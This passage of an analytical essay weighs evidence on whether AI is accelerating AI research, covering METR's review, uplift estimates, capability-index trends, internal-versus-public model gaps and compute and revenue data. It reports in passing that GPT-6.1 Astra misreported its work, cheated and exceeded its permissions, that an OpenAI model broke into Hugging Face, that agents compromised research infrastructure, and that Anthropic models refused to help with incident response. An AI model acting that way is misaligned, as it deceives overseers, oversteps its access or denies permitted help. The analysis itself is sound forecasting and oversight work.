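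This is an argument about what a sensible company would do, so it needs data on what Anthropic actually did. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made them worth buying, AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration too. Even then, Tadepalli's distinction matters for takeoff speed. If more than half of the acceleration needed extra research compute, the feedback loop would run more slowly when chips were in short supply, and a government could slow it further by limiting that supply.

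Lorica reports that METR also looked for obstacles to further acceleration and found no obvious ones for the next year. Outsiders can't examine the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, but researchers described "signs of life".

### Working backwards from progress to people

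In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Cotra works through the earlier steps in reverse. Training compute kept growing at its old rate, so software must have provided all the extra progress. To double the overall rate of progress, software would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain. She then assumes that labour and research compute matter equally, so the labour uplift must be the square of the gain in software progress, or 4 to 9.

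The table applies the same calculation to METR's central estimate and to the two values that wouldn't have surprised METR. The calculation assumes that software used to provide half of all progress, that research compute grew no faster than before, and that AI caused the whole acceleration.

| Speed-up in AI progress | Speed-up in software progress | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
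| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 |

The range is very wide because each step magnifies the uncertainty of the last. The labour uplift at the bottom of METR's range is close to Kwa's estimate of about 2.5. Under Amdahl's law, an uplift at the top would mean that AI had greatly sped up nearly every part of the job.

Cotra thinks the current figure may be about 10, because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. Researchers then need increasing help to maintain the new pace. A labour uplift of 10 means each researcher works ten times as fast. This is worth more than having ten times as many researchers, who would have to coordinate and get in each other's way.

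She notes that this matches what Anthropic's staff reported. In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Their agreement with Cotra's figure is also weak evidence, because her calculation can produce anything from 2.6 to 25, a range wide enough to match most surveys. The polls also didn't measure how useful the additional work was.

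### A threshold at two

A twofold speed-up in progress matters in practice because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, sets a threshold there. As Cotra describes it, the company crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and can plausibly attribute the difference to AI.

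In its public risk report of August, Anthropic called the acceleration significant but below a factor of 2. It was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below 2. Brinsa reports that METR used Anthropic's figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 for one leading indicator. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that the true acceleration could plausibly have exceeded 2.

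METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Before its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra believes it already has.

No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2, since the confidence interval alone runs from 1.5 to 2.8. If a company waits until it is sure it has passed 2, the true figure could already be well above that. It makes more sense to act when the estimate gets close to 2.

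### Extrapolating the uplift

The AI Futures Project uses coding uplift to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive. The simple version of the forecast assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so subtracting 1 leaves only what AI adds. Going from 1.1 to 1.2 therefore counts as a doubling, as does going from 2 to 3.

In the project's update for the second quarter of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo started from a coding uplift of 2 and put the Automated Coder milestone at an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings. The milestone is about 21 months away if each doubling takes five months, or about 15 months away if each takes 3.5.

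All three inputs are matters of judgement. For the starting point, Kokotajlo weighed METR's trial results, which he treated as close to a lower bound, against the fourfold figure from Anthropic's survey and Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7 for research labour as a whole. He set the endpoint at 20, below the 32 in the median case of the project's full model, because he thinks the model leaves out some less efficient ways of getting coding done with AI. Using 32 instead adds three to four months at the slower pace.

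The doubling time has the most data behind it, but the data come from the same surveys. Staff estimates of coding uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. The project lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview had been unusually good for its date. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who expected slower growth. He argues that a constant tendency to exaggerate wouldn't explain such rapid growth. That is fair, but the tendency may grow too, because people can become more enthusiastic as models improve.

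Much depends on the starting point, as the table shows for an endpoint of 20.

| Starting uplift | Source of the figure | Months at a 5-month doubling | Months at a 3.5-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Upper result of METR's February update | 33 | 23 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 | 15 |
| 4 | Anthropic's spring surveys | 13 | 9 |
| 12 | Anthropic's October Slack polls | 4 | 3 |

The last row is a poor basis for forecasting the end of human programming, because the October polls were emoji votes about people's work in general, not only coding. But METR's assessment suggests that 2 is now too low a starting point. If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, Cotra's calculation puts the uplift for research labour as a whole at 4 or more, and the uplift for coding is probably higher. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a newer forecast from the AI Futures Project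 among the reactions to METR's report.

### What fast and slow takeoff predict

People who expect a slow takeoff can accept that AI provides a large coding uplift and even a large labour uplift. They expect these to produce a smaller speed-up in progress, because researchers will run short of computing power and good ideas. In that case, staff would report ever larger uplifts while models kept improving at about twice the old rate, or slowed back towards the old rate. A fast takeoff requires the speed-up in progress itself to keep growing, from twice the old rate to three times and beyond.

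The two would be easiest to tell apart if a company measured coding, labour and progress at the same time, with the same definitions, every few months. The current figures come from different months, groups of staff and questions. If Anthropic's polls reached 30 next year and its models were still improving at twice the old pace, the extra speed would be getting lost between the researchers' work and the finished model, most likely while they waited for chips.

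## Is AI progress itself speeding up?

If AI speeds up AI research, models must eventually improve faster. A plot of capability over time would then bend upward by more than the growth in computing power could explain. Checking for this bend is the most direct test of a self-reinforcing takeoff, and it requires less trust in the companies than staff surveys do, because outsiders can test any released model. But capability has no natural unit, and the curve can bend for reasons unrelated to automated research.

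### One scale from many benchmarks

A single benchmark rarely stays useful long enough to show a bend. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI launched with nearly 40 benchmarks, puts them all on one scale. It works on the same principle as a smaller index of maths tests in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which uses this formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

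Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the test and *a* is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best match all the scores at once. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models' scores link those tests.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and an *a* of 0.1. A model with an ability of 150 would score 50%, one at 164 would score 80% and one at 178 would score 94%. Ability rises by 14 points each time, but the score rises by 30 percentage points and then by only 14. On this benchmark alone, progress would seem to have slowed.

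Scores near the top of a benchmark are a poor measure of ability. Under the formula, going from 98% to 99% takes as much extra ability as going from 50% to 67%, so one lucky answer in a hundred can greatly raise a model's estimated ability. Latent Space reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath and 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3. The index's ranking of the best models now depends largely on the few benchmarks that are still hard for them.

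### Fourteen points a year, then a jump

The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores other models relative to them, so its zero has no meaning. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year.

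The table compares some of the record-holders with that trend. Epoch fitted the trend to models released up to June 2026, so the last two trend values are projections.

| Model | Released | Score | Trend on that date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 137.3 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 152.4 | −2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 | +1.6 |
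| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Around early September 2026 | 169 | 165 | +4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 174 | 168 | +6 |

At the trend rate of 14 points a year, the five-point gain between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 would have taken a little over four months, but it took about two. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, the score rose by 11.5 points in five months, also twice the trend rate, so Fable 5.2 reached 174 about five months earlier than the trend implied.

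That gap is large by past standards, as the 13 record-holders up to June were all within about 2.2 points of the line, but they were bound to lie close to it because Epoch fitted the line to those same models. Fable 5.2 is just inside Epoch's 90% prediction interval for the next record-holder, which ran from 164.5 to 174.1 for 12 November and also allows for errors in the scores and the slope.

Epoch has also changed its scoring method since making that projection. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) explains that the change moved the scores of stronger models by about one point on average, so the 174 and the projection aren't on quite the same scale. The new method also shows how hard it is to rank models with similar scores. It gives GPT-6 Astra only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. *The Epoch Brief* also notes that Fable 5.2's score is just one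 data point.

GPT-6 Astra was already above the line before Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 later in November, so an error in one model's score can't explain the whole rise. There was a burst of progress in the second half of 2026, but five months is too short to tell whether it was the start of a faster trend, especially as the new models may have benefited from changes that companies can't repeat every few months. Latent Space called GPT-6 Astra OpenAI's first "Stargate and lightly looped" model. Stargate is OpenAI's huge data-centre programme, and a looped model runs some of its layers more than once.

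### The curve has bent before

An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with growth speeding up in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up that year, by about 40%. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, when AI was doing very little AI research by itself.

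In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether a smooth acceleration explained the data better than a single change of pace. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability, including a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, and repeated this with each new observation added.

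For three of the four measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. Several accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the test couldn't rule them out. The fourth measure, from the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Perhaps companies hadn't trained their models for those conditions, or the benchmark had too little data from before reasoning models.

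The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where results are easy to check and reinforcement learning works well. The index could therefore rise faster even if the skills that limit AI research, such as deciding which experiments are worth running, improved no faster than before.

In 2024, the pace of AI progress more than doubled without much help from automated research, then stayed constant for almost two years. Another doubling could happen the same way, whereas a feedback loop should keep increasing the pace.

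### The Mythos jump

Anthropic's own version of the index had already shown a warning sign of acceleration in spring 2026. On its graph, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February, and Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, scored about 161. The scale includes internal benchmarks, so these scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's.

Anthropic calculated that its models had improved by 15.7 points a year up to Opus 4.6 and by 67.4 points a year after it, or 4.28 times as fast. Two months at the faster rate equals 8.6 months at the earlier one, so people claimed that Anthropic had made more than eight months' progress in two.

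The figure depends heavily on where the new line starts. If it starts one model earlier, at Opus 4.5, the slope is 28.8 points a year, only 1.86 times the old slope. A line that begins just before an unusually good model will look steep. At the old rate, the eight-point rise on the graph would take about six months, not 8.6.

A larger training run may explain part of the jump. Ryan Greenblatt guessed that training Mythos Preview took about 10^27 computing operations, and that bigger or better pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) accounted for much of the improvement. A run that size roughly fits the industry's long-term growth in training compute, so it would explain a jump above Anthropic's trend only if the company's earlier models had used less compute than the industry trend.

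Epoch's records suggest that Anthropic had some catching up to do. OpenAI and Google DeepMind made the first 12 of those 13 record-holders, and Anthropic made the last, Fable 5. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the frontier for a while without speeding up the frontier itself.

Another possibility is that Anthropic trains more heavily for the tests it uses internally. Ramez Naam tried to convert the Mythos result to Epoch's scale and got a less impressive jump. But Naam used a Claude model for the conversion, and at least one older score on the resulting graph didn't match the public one.

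Anthropic gave a third explanation. After interviewing the people involved, it said it was confident that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from the AI models of the time. It did not publish the details but shared more of them with outside reviewers. If this account is right, the jump came from a one-off improvement in method and is not evidence of a feedback loop.

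The next results suggested a burst rather than a lasting acceleration. Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview, and its score fit the old trend. In June, Latent Space relayed Anthropic's score of 161.29 for Mythos 5, practically the same as its predecessor's. If Anthropic hadn't changed its scale in between, the top score had risen eight points in the four months since February, about one and a half times the old pace. A lasting acceleration became the better explanation only with newer, unreleased models, as METR found in the autumn.

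### Removing the growth in hardware

An acceleration in AI progress supports the feedback loop only if it didn't come simply from companies using more chips. Growth in the overall chip supply doesn't seem to explain it. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. But individual companies can still give a larger share of their chips to training, so the global total doesn't rule out chips as the cause.

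Algorithmic efficiency is a cleaner measure. It tracks how much less computation is needed each year to reach a fixed score. If reaching a certain score takes 9 × 10^25 operations one year and 3 × 10^25 the next, efficiency has tripled. Researchers multiply this gain by the growth in actual computation to get the growth in effective compute. A company that trains with four times as many operations and triples its efficiency has increased effective compute twelvefold.

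*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is a 2.8-fold efficiency gain per year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold (halving times of 14 and 5 months). If AI doubled the pace of software progress, efficiency would double every four months, an 8-fold gain per year. Outsiders could easily miss much of that change because the existing uncertainty is so large.

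Researchers also dispute what these estimates measure. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold efficiency gain over the same period. Innovations tested in small experiments or described in other research explained less than a hundredfold of it. Most of the gain they could explain came from replacing an older design with the transformer, which underlies today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, so some apparent algorithmic progress depends on having more hardware and would fade in a takeoff with a fixed stock of chips.

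The best models are the hardest to measure because companies keep the size of their training runs secret. Outsiders can test Fable 5.2, for example, but they can't tell how much computation was used to train it.

### Is *r* above 1?

The number *r*, which decides whether fully automated research would speed up or slow down with fixed hardware, is even less certain. A rough estimate takes one division:

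*r* = doublings of software efficiency per year ÷ doublings of cumulative research effort per year

If efficiency doubles every eight months, the numerator is 1.5 doublings a year. Research effort is harder to count, but growth in research and engineering staff gives a starting point. That staff grew 97% a year at OpenAI and 152% a year at Anthropic, or 0.98 and 1.33 doublings a year. When growth is steady, cumulative effort grows at the same rate. The table combines these figures with the range for efficiency.

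| Time for efficiency to double | *r* if effort grows 97% a year | *r* if effort grows 152% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 8 months | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 14 months | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The table is an illustration, because its efficiency figures end in 2023 and its staff figures are from 2026. Headcount also leaves out the research AI now does and the growth in computing power for experiments. If total research effort has grown faster than headcount, *r* is lower than the table suggests.

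More careful estimates have the same problem. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, 2025) used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which extends well below 1, unlike Eth and Davidson's guess.

According to Mowshowitz, METR looked for strong diminishing returns at Anthropic and didn't find them. That counts somewhat against a very low *r*, but Anthropic was also adding people and chips, which can hide diminishing returns. The value of *r* could also fall as researchers use up the easier improvements, so even a good estimate for 2026 might not hold during a takeoff.

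### How many releases would it take?

A new record-holder appeared about every 53 days between September 2024 and June 2026. At twice the trend rate, the best model would be two points above the old trend line after one such interval and six points above it after three, so three records in a row are enough to notice that the rate has doubled. It takes much longer to see whether the pace is still increasing.

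The table starts from Fable 5.2's score of 174 and shows where the record would be under five simple assumptions.

| What happens after November 2026 | May 2027 | November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress slows to 6 points a year | 177 | 180 |
| Scores return to the old trend line | 175 | 182 |
| The jump lasts, but growth returns to 14 points a year | 181 | 188 |
| Growth settles at 28 points a year | 188 | 202 |
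| Growth rises steadily from 28 to 56 points a year | 192 | 216 |

The last two rows are only about four points apart in May 2027, and a single model's score can easily be off by three. By November they are 14 points apart. It would take about a year, or seven record-setting releases, to tell a feedback loop from another one-off change like the one in 2024.

The strongest evidence of a fast takeoff would be a rate of improvement that kept rising over that year at several companies while their computing power grew no faster than before. The rise should also show up in work that a computer can't easily check, where the best models still fall short. A rise confined to maths and code, or to one company that had been behind, would be much weaker evidence.

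A slowdown would be just as hard to recognize at first. If scores returned to the old trend line, no model would set a new record until about April 2027, and people would probably say that progress had stalled, even though scores were only back on the old trend. By November 2027, scores on the old line would still be only two points away from scores under a real slowdown to 6 points a year. A real slowdown would be more believable if new models also stopped improving on benchmarks where they still had plenty of room to improve, since the index could flatten because it had run out of hard questions.

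METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) set a stricter test. It asked forecasters whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. That is three times the earlier pace, sustained for too long to be the result of one unusually good model or one large training run. But the test is far too slow to serve as a warning. Cotra calculates that if the current acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, before a two-year test starting now would be half finished.

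## What can internal deployment reveal?

Outsiders can test a model only once its developer gives them access, so public capability charts lag behind the best AI inside the companies. Internal deployment, a company's use of its own models, often starts weeks or months before release, and some models are never released. If automated research began to speed up its own progress, companies would have a growing reason to delay release.

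### Why a company might keep its best model

A company can sell a model and use it for research at the same time, so it has a reason to hold the model back only if selling it has drawbacks. One is that chips serving customers can't run the company's own agents or experiments. Another is that rivals can buy access and speed up their own research. While AI helps researchers only a little, the revenue outweighs both drawbacks. If the best model made research several times faster, a few months of exclusive use could be worth more than the sales.

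Toner and colleagues suggest tracking the gap between the models a company uses for AI research and the ones it releases, and they rate this among the easier indicators to collect. A widening gap would be evidence for a fast takeoff. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, writes in Astral Codex Ten that the team expects companies to release few new models during an intelligence explosion, because they would rather use the resources to speed it up. The team thinks the public might not have very good AI products by the time the first data centre full of superintelligences is running.

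In a slow takeoff, exclusive use of a model would rarely be worth delaying its release, and competition would push companies to sell each model as soon as it was ready. The gap between internal use and release would stay short, or vary for reasons unrelated to research.

The number of releases is a poor measure of the gap between a company's internal and public models. Even in a fast takeoff, a company has to pay for its chips, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for expected stock market listings. A company that needs revenue could sell a steady stream of good models while keeping a much better one. A short head start could also have lasting effects. The Rundown AI points out that researchers who get a model early gain experience working with it, which they keep after the public gets access.

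### How long is the gap?

The dates are clearest for Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the company gave its staff access to an early version on 24 February, after a 24-hour alignment review, its first review of this kind. It announced the model on 7 April but gave access only to partners that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work. Other customers had to wait for Claude Fable 5, which became available on 9 June, according to the website mythos.one. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the company developed the Fable models to release capabilities of this level more broadly.

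Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, described ten mathematical results that OpenAI had obtained with an internal version of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, beginning with selected organizations. It therefore had a working version at least a month before release, but the exact gap is not known.

| Capability | Earliest known internal use | Access outside the company | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
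| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February | 7 April, selected partners | 42 days |
| Similar capability, sold as Claude Fable 5 | 24 February | 9 June, general | 105 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 August or earlier | 3 September, selected organizations | At least 33 days |

One model from each company isn't enough to show whether the gap is widening, but the Anthropic figures do show that staff had time to benefit from the model before customers did. When the company polled its researchers in March about how much Mythos Preview increased their output, no customer could use it yet.

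The gap between internal and public models may not close on release day either. On 1 September, two days before Astra came out, OpenAI began using a newer internal model on some of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of hard questions in mathematics. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company used about 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars to solve one about how fluids move.

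A month later, on 6 October, OpenAI gave a much larger display of unreleased capability when it posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. They contained solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), so the model solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them.

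The number of problems tried is more useful for measuring the gap between internal and public models than the number of manuscripts. In August, Willison noted that OpenAI didn't say how many problems it had tried without success, and a company that tries enough problems can make a modest model look brilliant. Outsiders could give later public models similar problems, one prompt each, and see when they matched the 9% success rate. The problems would have to be new, because later models may have trained on the published solutions.

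The manuscripts alone show that the model existed by 6 October, but not when staff began using it, whether it helped with AI research, or whether OpenAI ever meant to sell it. Some internal models aren't early versions of products. During a test in the summer, one of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI later described the model as a research prototype it had never intended to release. Comparing such a prototype with the latest product could make the gap look enormous even if researchers hardly used the prototype.

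Released models can also be less useful to customers than to their developers. Fable 5 passes high-risk requests to an older model, according to mythos.one. Forlini (2026) reports that Anthropic's models refused to help Hugging Face respond to an attack, so the company used an open-source Chinese model instead. The gap between what developers and customers can do with a model can therefore be close to zero for ordinary programming and large for cybersecurity.

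### Days or capability?

If AI progress speeds up, the same delay between internal deployment and public release leaves the public further behind in capability. A 105-day delay leaves the public about 4 points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the old trend of 14 points a year, about 8 points behind at 28 points a year, and about 16 at 56 points a year. If companies disclosed only dates, outsiders could see a constant delay and miss a fast takeoff.

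A 105-day lag in public models would also use up much of the available warning time. In a ten-month takeoff, people testing those models would be seeing AI as it was about a third of the takeoff earlier.

Public comparisons between companies leave out the time that models are used internally before release. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best models with freely downloadable weights had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, but it compared only released models. Adding the waits in the table would put the downloadable models five to seven and a half months behind what the leading companies use themselves.

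### Delays with other causes

Someone could easily mistake a safety decision for hoarding, as the case of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra shows. The company had planned to launch the model in October. It was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help, according to Zeff (2026) in the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. But in alignment tests, it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to continue without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it wouldn't release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

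On a chart of internal and public capabilities, OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra would look just like a company keeping its best model for itself. OpenAI's other releases suggest it wasn't doing that, since GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna had all come out that same month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The model's lying and cheating would also have made it risky to use for research, because agents that misreport their work can ruin experiments.

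Safety concerns had already delayed other models. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale largely because of its hacking ability. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections against misuse and unauthorized actions. Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that businesses got it first so they could fix their vulnerabilities.

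Delays like these are weak evidence about takeoff speed, because dangerous capabilities need safeguards however gradually they arrive. But Anthropic's researchers had Mythos Preview six weeks before its partners did, and that head start was equally useful to them whatever the reason for the delay.

To tell hoarding from caution, outsiders would need to know whether the company kept using the withheld model for its own research and whether it was assigning staff and chips to fix the stated problem. A gap that widened at several companies at once, without a safety finding to explain it, would be much more alarming than a delay at one. Differences between companies also need careful interpretation. In August, OpenAI paused some work over safety while Anthropic insisted that its own measures were good enough, so their release dates could have diverged even if AI was doing the same amount of research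 at both.

### Three traces inside the company

A company that reserved its best model for internal research would have to run it on computing hardware, change what its staff did and let it take actions, each of which leaves records.

| Record | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff | When the signal would come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Internal agents take a rapidly growing share from customers | Customers' share holds up, because sales pay for the chips | Within days inside the company; months later outside, if at all |
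| Hiring | Junior hiring stops, then total headcount levels off | Companies keep hiring people for work AI can't do | Months after the work has changed |
| Permissions | AI gains the right to start large training runs within months | People keep approving costly or irreversible actions | Before AI takes the actions, if the list matches practice |

Chan and colleagues propose measuring how companies divide computing power among training, experiments, evaluation, internal agents and customers. Companies already track most of this to control costs, but the data are commercially sensitive, and in 2024 many leading developers stopped disclosing even how much computation they used for pretraining. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday shows heavy internal use, but not how much computing power was diverted from customers to support it.

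Customers might not notice a shift of computing power towards internal agents, because the total supply is growing. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power and uses 50 for customers, 10 for internal agents and 40 for everything else. A year later it has 250 units and uses 75 for customers, 75 for internal agents and 100 for everything else. Internal agents' share has tripled, from 10% to 30%, and their computing power has grown 7.5-fold, but customers still have 50% more than before. The shift would cause shortages and higher prices only if internal use grew so fast that customers' supply fell behind their demand, and a popular new product could cause the same shortages.

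Toner and colleagues suggest a finer measure, the ratio of computing power spent on AI-designed experiments to that spent on human-designed ones. This would show how far managers trust AI's research taste. A quick rise in this ratio would be hard to explain in a slow takeoff limited by human judgement, whereas a rise in internal agent use could just mean more coding.

The mix of jobs at an AI company should change before the total number does. Toner and colleagues give the example of a company that lays off junior research engineers and hires research scientists, which would suggest that it expects AI to take over the engineering soon but not the science. Chan and colleagues recommend counting researchers by team and seniority, and leaving out product and sales staff. Outsiders can estimate some of this from LinkedIn, but funding and the job market also affect hiring.

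Even a complete hiring freeze would take time to recognize from headcount. OpenAI's research and engineering staff has been growing by roughly 97% a year, or 6% a month. If hiring stopped and nobody left, headcount would be only 16% below its trend after three months, and outsiders would then have to find out why. Job advertisements would disappear before that gap became clear, so they are a better indicator.

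Permission lists could give the earliest warning of the three. They record whether AI may take actions such as changing production code, launching training runs, deploying models and accessing sensitive data, and what human review each action needs. A company has to decide this before it can use agents, so compiling the list should be fairly easy.

A company's written permissions for its AI agents may not match what happens in practice. People may approve every request without reading it, or grant exceptions so often that the rules hardly matter. Agents can also exceed their permissions, as GPT-6.1 Astra did in testing. And companies may tighten permissions because their models have become more capable, so stricter rules aren't necessarily a sign of slower progress.

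### OpenAI's summer of restrictions

OpenAI published a rare record of computing power moving between models, though it covers only certain reinforcement learning workloads. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service that training depended on, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. Computing power for this kind of training fell sharply. Until 6 August, most of the computing power left for Astra-class experiments went to runs meant to test the safety and security improvements.

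On 7 August, OpenAI confined Astra to more secure research environments because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

OpenAI gave no absolute amounts, but the percentages determine the proportions. Let *A* be the Astra-class allocation before the change and *O* the allocation to all other models:

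0.172 × *O* ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 × *A*, so *O* ≈ 2.9 × *A*

Astra-class models therefore had about a quarter of the total. The table sets that total at 100.

| Models | Before the restriction | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| All others | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some work, and an outsider could reasonably have concluded that the company was using much less computing power for training. Someone measuring its electricity use wouldn't have detected the second restriction, because these workloads shrank by only about 2% and were only part of what the company ran. The breakdown appeared on 6 September, a month after the restriction began.

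OpenAI can apparently move chips from one model to another within days. Training fell in July because the shutdown hit a service that many workloads shared, whereas the August restriction applied to one class of model and the chips went to others. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* adds that OpenAI wanted its restriction to work. A government that restricted only the most dangerous model might slow work on that model without much reducing total training.

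The data don't show whether research slowed. Researchers may learn much less from an hour of computing on an older model than from an hour on Astra, or nearly as much, and OpenAI didn't publish what the substitute experiments achieved. The data leave out the chips that serve customers, so outsiders can't tell whether customers lost or gained computing power. They also leave out the chips that run research agents, so internal agents could have doubled their share that week without changing any number in the table.

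## What do revenue, investment and adoption curves show?

Outsiders can't see how many chips serve customers, but they can follow how much customers pay. Training a model to do well on a test is easier than persuading thousands of businesses to keep paying for one that isn't useful, and businesses pay for plenty of messy work that benchmarks leave out. Revenue also has no maximum, so it can keep rising after a test runs out of hard questions, as METR's task set did at 16 hours.

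Revenue is harder to inflate than a benchmark score, at least at Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026 and now reports its accounts to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. But headlines mostly use a looser figure, the annualized run rate, which extrapolates a short period's revenue to a full year.

### Two companies, two curves

Anthropic's run rate reached about $81 billion on 31 October 2026, up 14% in a month. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*, explains that the company multiplies usage fees from the last 28 days by 13, then adds monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12. If a new model brings in an extra $500 million of usage in four weeks, the run rate rises by $6.5 billion, even if those customers then leave. Nobody outside the company has verified the figure. Under standard accounting rules, Anthropic's revenue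 from July to September was $16.96 billion, 12 times as much as a year earlier and equivalent to about $68 billion a year.

The table shows the run rate since 2024. The figures up to May come from the investment firm InterCapital, and the July figure from Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026).

| Date | Run rate | Growth since the row above, as an annual rate |
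|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $0.087 billion | – |
| End of 2024 | $1 billion | 12-fold |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | 9-fold |
| Late May 2026 | $47 billion | More than 50-fold |
| End of July 2026 | $65 billion | 6- to 7-fold |
| End of October 2026 | $81 billion | 2.4-fold |

Growth slowed sharply after May, but the last row averages two months of slow growth and one of fast growth. Revenue grew at a pace of about 1.7-fold a year in August and September, and almost 5-fold a year in October.

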